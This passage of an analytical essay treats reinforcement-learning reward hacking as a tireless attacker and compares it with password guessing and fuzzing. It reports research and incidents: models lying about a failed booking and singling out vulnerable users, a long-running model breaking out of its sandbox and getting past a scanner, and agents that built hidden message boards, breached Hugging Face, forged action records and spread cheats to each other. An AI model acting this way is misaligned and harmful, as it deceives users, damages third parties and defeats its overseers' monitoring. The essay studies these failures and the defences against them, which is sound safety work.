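where C and k are constants that depend on the model and the behavior. To estimate them, they fit a straight line to the ten riskiest requests in a small test, after transforming the probabilities so that the relationship becomes linear. They then extend the line to the number of requests expected in deployment.

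Suppose a test shows that Q(100) is about 1 in 22,000 and Q(1,000) about 1 in 150. Their natural logarithms are about −10 and −5, so a tenfold increase in requests halves the left side of the equation, from 10 to 5. Another tenfold increase, to 10,000 requests, halves it again to 2.5, which gives an elicitation probability of 8 percent. At 100,000 requests, the probability is 29 percent. A developer who tested 1,000 requests, with one answer to each, might see no failures and then release a model that fails more than a quarter of the time on its riskiest request.

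In one set of tests, Jones and colleagues generated requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 900 requests to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, and came within a factor of ten of the true value in 86 percent of cases. Across all the sizes they tried, the method underestimated this risk 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler statistical model. Underestimates matter most because they make a developer overconfident. The forecasts also depend heavily on which ten risky requests the test happens to include.

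In most of these experiments, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses other ways of giving the same information. Angell and colleagues estimate the chance of any harmful answer. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then correct for the change. If the altered model writes an answer a hundred times as often as the original, they count each occurrence as a hundredth of an answer. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer answers. They also found that an innocent rewording of a request could change its risk by several orders of magnitude, so a test needs realistic variety in its wording.

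*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) trains agents so that a fixed forecasting method can predict their worst failures from a small set of tasks. During training, a larger set of tasks represents deployment. Because probes and judges lost accuracy when their outputs were used in the reward, a developer using this approach should also check the forecasts with a method that wasn't used in training.

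None of these forecasts covers an exploit spreading through a live training loop. Jones and colleagues assume that requests in deployment resemble those in the test and that nobody adapts them to the model's responses. The model must also stay the same. Composer can change every five hours, so Cursor would need a new forecast for each version, and even those forecasts would not predict which exploits the next update will make more common.

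### What users notice and what they pay

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training, because the model can exploit any flaw in the process from data collection to the final reward. But they argue that it is also harder to get away with, because real users trying to get something done will object, whereas a model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score. Each attempted exploit therefore helps Cursor find flaws in its training and improve it.

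Cursor's cases partly support this. The fall in editing showed up in production data, and the company could correct the reward and release a new version within hours. However, Jackson and colleagues attribute the discovery to monitoring rather than complaints. Their further claim that a higher reward means a better model is true only if the reward reflects what users want, and both exploits arose because it did not.

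Users may also not complain because they don't know the model has deceived them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on ratings from simulated users. In one setting the model was supposed to book tickets, but its booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Because users rated the model poorly when it admitted the error, it learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. A real traveler would eventually discover the lie, but only after the good rating had entered the training data.

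In another setting, the model advised people tempted by harmful behavior such as drug use. Only 2 percent of the simulated users rewarded it for encouraging them, but the model learned to recognize those users from details about them and to behave properly with almost everyone else. The researchers had written the vulnerability into the users' descriptions, which probably made it easier to spot than in real conversations. Still, the result shows that averages can hide bad behavior toward a small group of users. If Composer learned to make half as many edits for 2 percent of its users, its overall editing rate would fall by about 1 percent, less than the gains Cursor measured in its live comparison. To find such an exploit, a developer would have to compare groups of users and read samples of conversations, including those with good ratings.

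Even when this works, the attempts have already harmed users. Cursor's customers lost time to broken commands and needless questions, and OpenAI's model encouraged some users when they needed caution. Neither group had agreed to help find flaws in a reward. After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said it would let problems with a model's behavior block a release even when user trials looked good, and that it would sometimes test new versions with volunteers first.

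## Persistence without fatigue: OpenAI's long-running model and the Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes limited internal use of a model that the company had trained to work on one problem for very long periods. Earlier OpenAI models stopped and returned to the user when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept trying. The model was useful because it persisted after failures. About two months before the publication, OpenAI had announced that the model had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

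In one test, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a significantly better method. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's chat service, but the contest rules required entrants to submit them publicly on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The test environment blocked outside access, but the model looked for a weakness, found one in an hour and submitted its entry. Earlier models had given up on this part of the task. OpenAI quickly withdrew the entry, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it.

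A person in the same position would probably have asked which instruction to follow. The public entry was worth little, so the gain G in the attacker's calculation was small. Spending an hour looking for a way out was worthwhile only if the cost C was close to zero.

In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem it had been given. When a scanner blocked the attempt, the model worked out how to get past it, explaining to the user what it was doing. OpenAI concluded that approving or blocking single actions is not enough for such a model, because each step can look acceptable even when no one would have approved the overall result.

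OpenAI paused access and made changes before restoring it to a limited group. It built new tests from the failures it had seen and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it and alert the user. It also made it easier for users to see what the model was doing, and trained the model to remember its instructions for longer, because its models had become worse at remembering them over long runs. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and it judged the ones they missed to be minor. It had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since restoring access.

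The memory problem complicates the idea of an attacker that never tires. Over long tasks, these models kept up their effort but lost track of their instructions. A tired burglar goes home, but a model in that state may carry on with less regard for what its developers told it.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

On the day it published that account, OpenAI found evidence linking its models to a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The new session monitor was not involved, because OpenAI was testing the models without its usual safeguards to measure their full abilities. OpenAI published a technical report on the intrusion in August. The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff members wrote it with a researcher from Redwood Research, an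 AI safety organization.

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent receives a program with a known vulnerability and must exploit it to retrieve a secret string called a flag. OpenAI meant the agents to have no access to the internet or to each other. But they all installed software through the same internal service, and some found that they could use it to leave messages. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and collaboration. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model.

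| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | During training, an agent leaves a note on the shared service asking for a missing file |
| Late May | Agents reach the internet, and an internal team notices this and the messages |
| June 27 | An alert leads responders to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advise that it need not stop |
| July 4–6 | Heavy use by agents crashes the service, and OpenAI rebuilds it, which erases the messages |
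| July 7–8 | Testing resumes, and within about a day agents have a new message board and internet access |
| July 10 | An agent finds Hugging Face credentials exposed online and shares them |
| July 11–13 | Agents run commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and copy four private code repositories |
| July 13 | Hugging Face shuts the remaining agents out |
| July 19–21 | An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads it to the connection, which it then discloses |

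The July 19 alert concerned a separate intrusion into OpenAI's infrastructure, in which agents read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

METR counted about 1,200 agents on the main message board between July 8 and July 13. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If that means at least 20,000, at most 6 percent of them used the board.

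One agent started the message board after concluding that its task was impossible and noticing that other agents were using the same service. Its first message was a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the discovery formula, if only one agent in 10,000 were inclined to start such a board, a group of 20,000 would have an 86 percent chance of including at least one.

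### What pooling does to the odds

The models' parameters did not change during the July tests, but the agents could learn of each other's results through the message board. Suppose each agent, working alone, has one chance in 1,000 of finding a particular exploit during its run. With 1,200 agents, there is a 70 percent chance that at least one will find it, and if they share everything they find, all of them will then have it.

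The calculation assumes the agents search independently, but copies of one model tend to have the same ideas. For example, two agents separately invented personal mailboxes on the board within about five hours of each other. The agents also interfered with each other. Some overwrote shared work that others had asked them to leave alone, and one gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan before going ahead. Even so, METR judged that the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even in a very long run.

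In a Google DeepMind experiment, 100 agents pooled discoveries another way. The developers had built a shared library to spread successful work, so the agents did not need to improvise a channel. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes how one agent found a flaw in the program that checked mathematical proofs. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to the library, where other agents looking for good techniques found the fraudulent ones. The group had soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

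### Impossible tasks and long runs

OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22 percent), but these made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 percent of the programs cannot be exploited through the intended vulnerability, which was not by design. An agent given such a task could earn nothing by honest work, so only a penalty could make cheating unprofitable.

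The agents seldom gave up. OpenAI gave some of its models far more reasoning tokens than its public products allow, to find the limits of their abilities, and agents that reasoned for longer were more likely to join the message board. This could happen even if agents did not grow bolder as they worked, because a longer run gives them more time to find the board. An agent with a constant 1 percent chance per hour of finding it would have a 1 percent chance in a one-hour run and a 38 percent chance in a two-day run. But OpenAI also observed that agents often turned to more out-of-bounds methods as time went on. Both effects probably contributed, since an agent that has exhausted the permitted methods has only out-of-bounds ones left to try.

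Training had also rewarded such methods. OpenAI reviewed millions of attempts from training and testing. In one training run that contributed to the research model, it found that agents increasingly probed systems outside their task, most often when the tools they expected were missing or broken. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a high reward. In another, an agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp, but its interface had no way to set the time. The agent gave itself administrator rights on the machine, changed the time and earned the reward.

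Unauthorized communication followed a similar course. Its overall rate stayed fairly flat during the run, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI believes unauthorized communication began when agents carried over habits from tasks where they had an official tool for working together. The research model had trained while the first message board existed, which may explain why agents needed only about a day to build another.

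These findings support the premise that training keeps and amplifies whatever works, this time in a developer's own runs rather than a laboratory experiment. They do not establish how much of the July behavior came from training, because OpenAI had no otherwise identical model that had never earned those rewards for comparison. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says only that the reinforcement may have contributed.

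### Agents with something to lose

These agents had limits, contrary to the simplest form of the argument, in which nothing limits the attacker's search. Each had a token budget, and many planned around it. The agent that started the board passed its notes to another agent with the same task and a much larger budget. The second agent became a coordinator and gave out hundreds of assignments.

Some of the group's experiments could ruin the chances of the agent that ran them. Coordinators therefore recruited agents that had little budget left or believed they had already disqualified themselves. One agent volunteered for a test that might shut it down permanently. After it announced the test, the others never heard from it again, and they warned everyone not to repeat it. Another agent still had a very large budget and hesitated to end its run early to gather information for the group. It eventually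 agreed, reasoning: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

Others refused after a similar calculation. One agent had proposed an experiment to learn how the scorer worked, and had prepared a version for its own final submission. It then estimated that its existing method would fail less than 5 percent of the time, that the experiment would help only in those cases, and that the risk of ruining its submission might be more than 20 percent. It canceled the experiment minutes before submitting.

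These agents made a calculation similar to that of Herley's criminals, with their own chance of passing in place of money. An agent with an impossible task had almost no chance of passing, so it lost little by sacrificing its run. Someone who volunteers for the riskiest part of a burglary can go to prison even with no prospect of a share. The agents had no equivalent loss to weigh, and many also did work that could only benefit others. This behavior may come from their training in collaboration, a possibility that one OpenAI researcher raised but METR did not investigate.

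Neither report gives much evidence of fatigue among the agents. Activity on the board fell sharply on July 12, mainly because a large share of the agents stopped at once, at about 01:30. METR thinks an outside process ended their runs. When Hugging Face revoked its credentials the next day, some of the remaining agents planned to wait until access returned. The main coordinator seemed to stop pursuing Hugging Face after finding no connection to the programs it was trying to reach, but its record ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of budget instead.

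### Days of work to defeat a check that did not exist

Within hours of starting the board, the agents had a cheat that worked on every task. They had found out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could calculate the right ones, submit them, and pass without attacking anything. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher on the METR inquiry, wrote in a summary with the same title that this took them less than four hours.

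Most agents held back. Their instructions said they would fail if they used anything other than the intended vulnerability, and agents that had reached the internet read the same rule in the ExploitGym paper. They concluded that a scorer would check the record of their actions and disqualify any agent that had obtained the flag another way. Agents that had already seen their flag called themselves "poisoned". But METR understands that OpenAI never implemented this check, and OpenAI confirms that its scorer checked only the flag.

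The agents then worked for days on ways to make the cheat look legitimate. They tried to substitute easier programs for the ones they had to attack, to alter the records of their own actions, and to interfere with the scoring. Agents had inserted false entries in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 records that METR examined. These entries were all small tests and were easy to spot. By July 13 METR had seen no sign that the group had found a general way past the imagined check.

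This work led the agents to attack Hugging Face in search of information about the scorer. METR had an AI model read the records of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and list their apparent reasons. An agent could have more than one reason.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
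| Credentials or infrastructure for general use | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Restarting or replacing the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The model classified understanding the scorer as the main motive for about 60 percent of the agents, and finding solutions or records as the main motive for about 30 percent. METR did not have time to check these classifications in detail, so the smaller differences mean little.

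The prospect of detection stopped hundreds of agents from using an exploit that would have worked, so the premise that nothing frightens the policy is wrong as stated. Many of them had no honest way to pass, so the agents looked for an exploit that the check would miss, and they had time to keep looking. If they had known that there was no check, they would probably have submitted their flags and finished, leaving OpenAI with false test scores but perhaps no break-in to report. By OpenAI's account, what the agents did brought no improvement in their scores.

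The agents often reasoned about automated checks, but very rarely about avoiding detection by people. A search of all the records found three to six agents that considered alerting a human to what was happening, and none that tried.

Many agents recognized that the attack lay outside their task. One refused to take part, and another could have shut down Hugging Face's servers but decided not to. When an agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, a second agent objected that this would be social engineering, and the first dropped the idea. METR concluded that such concerns seldom changed what the agents did. One reasoned that the attack went beyond its intended scope, then added: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

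### How one accepted cheat spreads

That agent cited its peers as a reason to continue, but it is hard to tell from the incident how much influence they had. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. The agents that found it may therefore have been more willing than others to follow a bad example.

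*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) removed this difficulty by controlling what each agent saw. Its 17 experiments gave each of 20,111 agents a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution would fail. The instructions forbade tampering with the tests or writing code to satisfy one particular test, and told the agent to report a task it could not complete. An agent cheated if it broke these rules to make the faulty test pass.

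Among agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna, 7 percent cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put such agents into teams of 4 or 16, where they could read the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. In the first round, before there was any code to read, 33 percent cheated. Vaid traced the increase to a sentence in the team instructions stating that the system accepted any code that passed the visible tests. When agents working alone received the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated.

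In later rounds, 94 percent of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. A further experiment varied how many accepted cheats an agent saw and measured the percentage of agents that cheated.

| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44 | 96 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 86 | 94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17 | 58 | 68 |

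Most of the effect came from the first example. A posted cheat can make an agent more likely to use an exploit in two ways. It supplies a working method, so an agent looking for an exploit doesn't have to find one itself, and the label "accepted" suggests that cheating is allowed. Vaid separated the two effects by changing only the label. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced the share of agents that copied the cheat from 96 to 68 percent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34 percent of the agents that then saw them still cheated. Agents can therefore still use a rejected exploit as long as they can read it.

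Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw six neighbors' unlabeled work. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were always honest. Cheating among the rest rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. Forty-four percent of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. When the honest agents posted warnings that the test was faulty, cheating reached only 12 percent.

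Warnings were less effective once the system had accepted a cheat. In small teams, 20 percent of agents cheated after a warning if the earlier cheat carried no label, compared with 82 percent if the system had already accepted it. Vaid therefore recommends that a system accept work only after it passes hidden tests, and that warnings reach the team before the work is accepted. None of the agents that attacked Hugging Face gave such a warning. Some objected to particular steps, but they consulted no authority outside the group.

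Agents did not always keep cheating. Those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem in the same conversation 70 percent of the time, even with no further examples, compared with 32 percent of those that had started without one. The difference nearly disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on their second problem.

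Not every model copied the cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test in all of them. Vaid cautions that the ranking of models may depend on the setting, since another study found that an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. The experiments covered only programming problems with one faulty test, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat. They show that one example can change what a fixed model does, but they don't show how often a first example appears in real use.

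### Instructions, alarms and the cost of finding out

The model's tendency to break out also depended heavily on what it was told. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises systems outside its task while working on ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, using the instructions and tooling from OpenAI's commercial coding product could cut this tendency more than 100-fold, compared with the brief, generic instructions the company uses to test research models. The model's persistence in attacking obstacles is therefore not fixed. The result resembles the coding experiment in which one sentence about priorities stopped the cheating.

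How much protection this gives depends on the number of agents. Suppose 2 percent of 20,000 agents would break out under the generic instructions. A 100-fold reduction would leave about four on average, with a 98 percent chance of at least one. In July a single agent was enough to start the message board, but under the better instructions far fewer agents would have followed it.

OpenAI increasingly uses scoring that rewards a model for recognizing an impossible task and stopping safely or asking for help. Gans and Holden suggested a similar reward for stopping. OpenAI has also put two independent layers of network isolation around high-risk tests. An agent must now defeat both, so persistence alone helps it less.

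OpenAI's monitoring had detected the agents' activity well before the break-in. A team saw an agent using the first message board in late May, and responders saw it again in late June, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not understand what the messages meant. OpenAI estimates that its current monitor, which reads the models' reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face, though it made this estimate in hindsight, when it knew what to look for. Under its new rules, staff who receive a severe alert must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

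Reconstructing the agents' work was expensive. METR's inquiry used about $400,000 in API credits, which OpenAI provided for free so that METR could use its models. That is about $300 for each of the roughly 1,300 records. Many records ran to millions of tokens, so the three investigators could read only a small part of the material themselves during their six days at OpenAI.

The investigators relied on agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol for the rest. These agents also do not tire, but they made mistakes that the investigators were slow to notice, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record they were reading. One described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that it was malicious. GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had deliberately misrepresented some of what it read.

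## How security handles attackers whose attempts are already cheap: password guessing and fuzzing

Tireless automated attackers existed long before language models. Programs have guessed passwords for decades, and since the early 2000s security teams have routinely used fuzzers, which feed altered inputs to software until it crashes. Each failed attempt costs the attacker almost nothing. Security doesn't depend entirely on making attempts expensive, because passwords have survived despite cheap guessing. They had dominated logins for 50 years when Bonneau, Herley and colleagues (2015) reviewed them and found that large providers get by with this imperfect technology by adding defenses behind the login page.

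### Who counts the guesses

In an online attack, the attacker enters guesses at a site's login page. Every guess passes through the server, which can count failures and stop answering. In an offline attack, the attacker has stolen the site's password file. A careful site stores only a hash of each password, which is the output of a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The attacker hashes guesses on their own machines, where the server can't count or refuse them, and looks for a match.

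Florencio, Herley and van Oorschot (2014), in *An Administrator’s Guide to Internet Password Research*, estimated that a password must survive about a million (10<sup>6</sup>) guesses to be probably safe from an online attack, and about 100 trillion (10<sup>14</sup>) to be probably safe from an offline one. At ten million guesses per second, 100 trillion would take about four months. They also found that offline attacks are possible in far fewer circumstances than people generally believe.

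A site can limit an attacker to far fewer than a million online guesses. An older NIST guideline, which the blog Ride the Lightning quotes, allows 100 consecutive failures on one account in any 30 days, or about 1,200 a year. The table shows the chance of guessing a randomly chosen password under that limit and at the two thresholds.

| Random password | Possibilities | 1,200 guesses | 1 million guesses | 100 trillion guesses |
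|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 digits | 10,000 | 1 in 8 | certain | certain |
| 6 digits | 1 million | 1 in 830 | certain | certain |
| 8 lowercase letters | 209 billion | 1 in 174 million | 1 in 209,000 | certain |
| 12 lowercase letters | 95 quadrillion | 1 in 80 trillion | 1 in 95 billion | 1 in 950 |

A password of six random digits is decent on a site that enforces the NIST limit on failed logins, but it is worthless once the password file is stolen, because the thief can then guess without limit. How strong a password must be therefore depends on how many guesses the defender allows. Keeping an attacker's chance of success to one in a thousand requires a thousand times as many equally likely passwords as allowed guesses.

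Extra password strength between the two thresholds is wasted. Eight random letters are already enough to resist online guessing, and adding a ninth does not protect against offline guessing, because nine letters allow only 5.4 trillion combinations. *Pushing on String* calls this range the "don't care" region, and observes that companies with strict password rules seem to fare no better than companies without them. A training run has a similar region. If a developer hardens a scoring program so that an exploit turns up once in 100,000 attempts instead of once in 1,000, it will still turn up about 50 times in a run of five million attempts.

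### Lockouts, slow hashes and large keys

A lockout that counts failures separately for each account does little to stop an attacker who spreads guesses across many accounts. A site with ten million accounts that allows 100 failures per account each month allows a billion guesses a month in total. If one user in a thousand has chosen the most popular password, an attacker who tries that password once on every account will open 10,000 of them without triggering a lockout. R1-Zero similarly made few attempts at each question during training, but millions at the scoring program the questions shared.

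Sites therefore also watch for unusual volume. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* notes that attacks on millions of people are hard to hide, so they alert defenders and attract competing criminals. Even after a successful guess, banks can reverse most transfers once they discover fraud, so a thief needs a "money mule" who accepts the reversible transfer and sends the money on by an irreversible method. Each mule can be used for only one or two transfers, and thieves are limited more by recruiting mules than by stealing passwords.

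A site can defend against offline guessing by choosing a slow hash. Suppose checking a password takes a tenth of a second instead of ten microseconds. A user logging in barely notices, but an attacker with the same machines and four months now makes 10 billion guesses instead of 100 trillion, and the chance of finding a password of eight random letters falls from certainty to about 5 percent. Sites also add a different random value, called a salt, to each password before hashing it, so the attacker cannot test one guess against every user with a single computation.

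Friction that uses up a fixed budget can limit even an attacker it doesn't deter. A slow password hash, for example, would not deter a policy that receives no penalty for its attempts, but a training run has a fixed number of processor-hours. If each attempt takes 10,000 times as long, the run has time for only one ten-thousandth as many. An attacker with 10,000 times as many machines could still make the original number of attempts.

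Lengthening the secret is less work for the defender. Each added random letter multiplies the attacker's work by 26 without adding to the server's. A random 128-bit encryption key has 2<sup>128</sup>, or about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>, possible values, and an attacker who tried a trillion a second for a year would have about one chance in 10<sup>19</sup> of finding it.

These odds hold only if a wrong guess reveals nothing and the secret is unpredictable. If a badly written login page took slightly longer to reject a guess for each correct leading letter, an attacker could find the letters one at a time and guess a 12-letter password within 12 × 26 = 312 tries instead of 95 quadrillion. ExploitGym's flags became predictable once the agents worked out how the test generated them, and after that the number of possible flags no longer mattered.

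### Why the next bug costs more

A fuzzer might take a valid image file, change a few bytes at random, open the result in an image viewer and record whether the viewer crashes. It can do this more than a thousand times a second. The most popular fuzzers also track which parts of the program each input reaches. They keep any input that reaches new code and alter it further, so they build on partial successes, somewhat as reinforcement training does.

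Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, asked what an attacker gains from more machines. They used more than four years of processor time to fuzz almost 300 open-source programs, then simulated larger fleets by dividing the running time by the number of machines, so a crash after 64 minutes on one machine counted as a crash after one minute on 64 machines. This method overstates how well large fleets perform because it assumes that the machines share every discovery instantly and without overhead.

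With 512 machines, the fuzzers needed less than a minute to reproduce crashes that had taken one machine almost six hours. But each additional new bug required multiplying the number of machines, so each doubling of the fleet added about the same number of new bugs, or fewer.

The explanation is the discovery formula, added up over all the bugs in a program. If bug i turns up with probability p<sub>i</sub> per input, the expected number of different bugs after n inputs is

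S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − p<sub>i</sub>)<sup>n</sup>]

Suppose a program has one bug that appears once in 1,000 inputs, another once in 10,000, another once in 100,000, and so on. A million inputs will find about 3.7 bugs on average, ten million will find 4.7, and a hundred million 5.7. Each additional bug takes ten times as many inputs as the last, although the chance of finding any particular rare bug rises in proportion to the number of inputs.

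Böhme and Falk illustrate the law with Google, which was fuzzing its own and other software on more than 25,000 machines. Imagine that this fleet has stopped finding bugs, and that Google finds and fixes five more by running 2.5 million machines for a month. An attacker with the same fuzzer would then need 250 million machines to find another five in a month. (They also put the chance that five million machines would find a new bug at 15 percent or less. Five bugs per hundredfold increase works out to 0.75 per doubling, so the chance is closer to even.)

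The law holds when a few bugs are common and many are very rare, as seemed true of these programs. It fails if only one bug remains, or if all the bugs are equally hard to find, because then enough machines find them all at about the same time. Progress can also speed up suddenly, as it did when Böhme and Falk used more simulated machines to search libxml2, a library that reads structured text files. In the network analyzer Wireshark, by contrast, 64 simulated machines reached no more code in 45 minutes than eight did.

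### What the law implies for a policy

If a policy searched for exploits the way a fuzzer does, the law would be mostly good news for developers. If exploits follow the tenfold pattern in the example, a run the size of R1-Zero's, with 385 times as many attempts as the Kimi run, would find only about 2.6 more kinds of exploit. After a developer repaired everything a run found, a second run of the same length would find about 0.3 new kinds on average.

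But a policy does not need many exploits, because a single one can raise its reward on every task that shares the flaw, whereas security teams count bugs because each one threatens somebody. Most of a program's bugs also turn up early in fuzzing if nobody has fuzzed it before, as is the case with a newly written training environment. The fact that new exploits get harder to find therefore protects only developers who have already found and fixed the easy ones.

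Sharing useful inputs also helps. In a small experiment by Böhme and Falk, 32 fuzzers that did not share them did little better than 32 that ignored the program's internal behavior, but 32 with a common store of inputs did far better. The Hugging Face agents' message board was this kind of store, and a policy's parameters are too.

The more serious problem is that the law describes a fixed fuzzer making more attempts, while a language model can make better ones. Suppose a program rejects any file that does not end in the correct four-byte checksum, a number computed from the rest of the file. A blind fuzzer passes this test about once in 4.3 billion tries. A model that reads the code can compute the checksum and pass every time. Security practitioners who saw Böhme and Falk's results made a similar point to them. One said that a fuzzer that knows the grammar of its inputs can reduce the cost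 of a bug by orders of magnitude.

Language models now find bugs this way. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found more than 500 previously unknown high-severity flaws in open-source libraries with little or no prompting, according to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026). By Anthropic's account, relayed in eSecurity Planet's *Claude Opus 4.6 Exposes Hundreds of Open-Source Vulnerabilities*, the model studied past fixes to look for similar bugs that nobody had fixed, recognized patterns that often cause trouble, and in some cases analyzed the logic well enough to construct the input that would break it.

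Searching for bugs by reasoning probably still has diminishing returns, since the bugs a model misses after a long search are hard for that model to find. But a more capable model will find different bugs easy, and a defender cannot assume that an earlier search found them all. This applies to scoring programs as much as to image viewers. A policy that improves during training may easily find a flaw at step 5,000 that it had practically no chance of finding at step 50.

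Defenders can use the same tools. Anthropic recalls that when fuzzers first came into wide use, people feared they would help attackers, and they did, but they later became a standard part of defense. Developers could likewise set a model to attack their scoring programs before training starts. Repairs are slower than discoveries, however. By November 2, 2026, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 flaws that its models had found in 680 open-source projects, and it knew of patches for 629, or 12 percent. Some disclosures were presumably recent, but the figure suggests that finding bugs is no longer what limits defenders. Developers own the code of their scoring programs, though, so they can repair it at once.

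### Proofs that leave nothing to find

Each of the defenses so far reduces one of the two numbers in the discovery formula. Lockouts and slow hashes limit N, the number of attempts, while long keys reduce p, the chance that each attempt succeeds. A mathematical proof that a program has no flaw of a certain class makes p zero for that class, so no number of attempts will find one.

Such proofs used to take too much work for ordinary software. Verifying the operating system kernel seL4 took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. All the libraries are in OSS-Fuzz, Google's program for continuously fuzzing open-source software, so fuzzers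 had already tested their code.

The proofs are about 239 fuzz-test entry points, small programs that pass an input to a library so that a fuzzer can test it. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they prove that each compiled program will exit normally, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion (a check programmers write into their code), on any input under 64 MB. A proof covers all of the roughly 2<sup>512,000,000</sup> such inputs, while a fuzzer could try only a negligible fraction of them.

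A proof of this kind starts from a formal model of the machine, which defines what every instruction does. The prover states the property as a theorem about that model and derives it step by step. A separate program, the proof checker, accepts the proof only if each step follows, so the prover doesn't have to be honest or competent. An AI model can fail thousands of times without penalty and keep trying, which here helps the defender. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts the project's output at a billion lines of Rocq, a language for machine-checked proofs. A person reading a line per second would need 32 years to finish, so confidence has to rest on the checker, the model of the machine and the statement of the theorem.

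The proofs give no guarantee to an application that calls a library differently from the test programs. The test programs run on a single thread, doing one thing at a time, so the proofs do not cover errors caused by threads interfering with each other. The modeled machine has a RISC-V processor and a Linux environment, while most servers use x86 processors, whose instructions are harder to model. A week after Anthropic's announcement, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented what Leip believes is the first published proof covering the complete behavior of a Linux process running a common type of 64-bit x86 program. This is only a start, because the proof covers one program and required expert guidance as well as AI models.

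A more basic limit is that a library can run without crashing and still give the wrong answer. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe an Anthropic engineer who had a model formalize one of the company's software tools and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. They welcome this result but point out that it doesn't establish that the code is correct. They argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficulty moves to deciding what to prove and which assumptions to make. The verification company Galois is more hopeful. Its *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* suggests that proofs at scale could free security from the race to patch each new flaw. That may happen for memory errors, which everyone can define in the same way. It is much less likely when the flaw is that a program does something its owner didn't want, because someone first has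 to write down what the owner wants.

### Guarding a reward, a monitor and an isolated environment

Limiting attempts works poorly for a reward because training needs many scored attempts, and a developer who cuts them to prevent exploits also cuts what the policy can learn. Making undeserved success unlikely helps more. On a question with four options, a random guess earns the reward a quarter of the time, so guessing beats honest work on any problem the policy solves less than a quarter of the time. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, a guess earns the reward once in a thousand attempts. For programming tasks, a scorer can draw new random test inputs for each attempt, so that a program can't pass by hard-coding the expected outputs.

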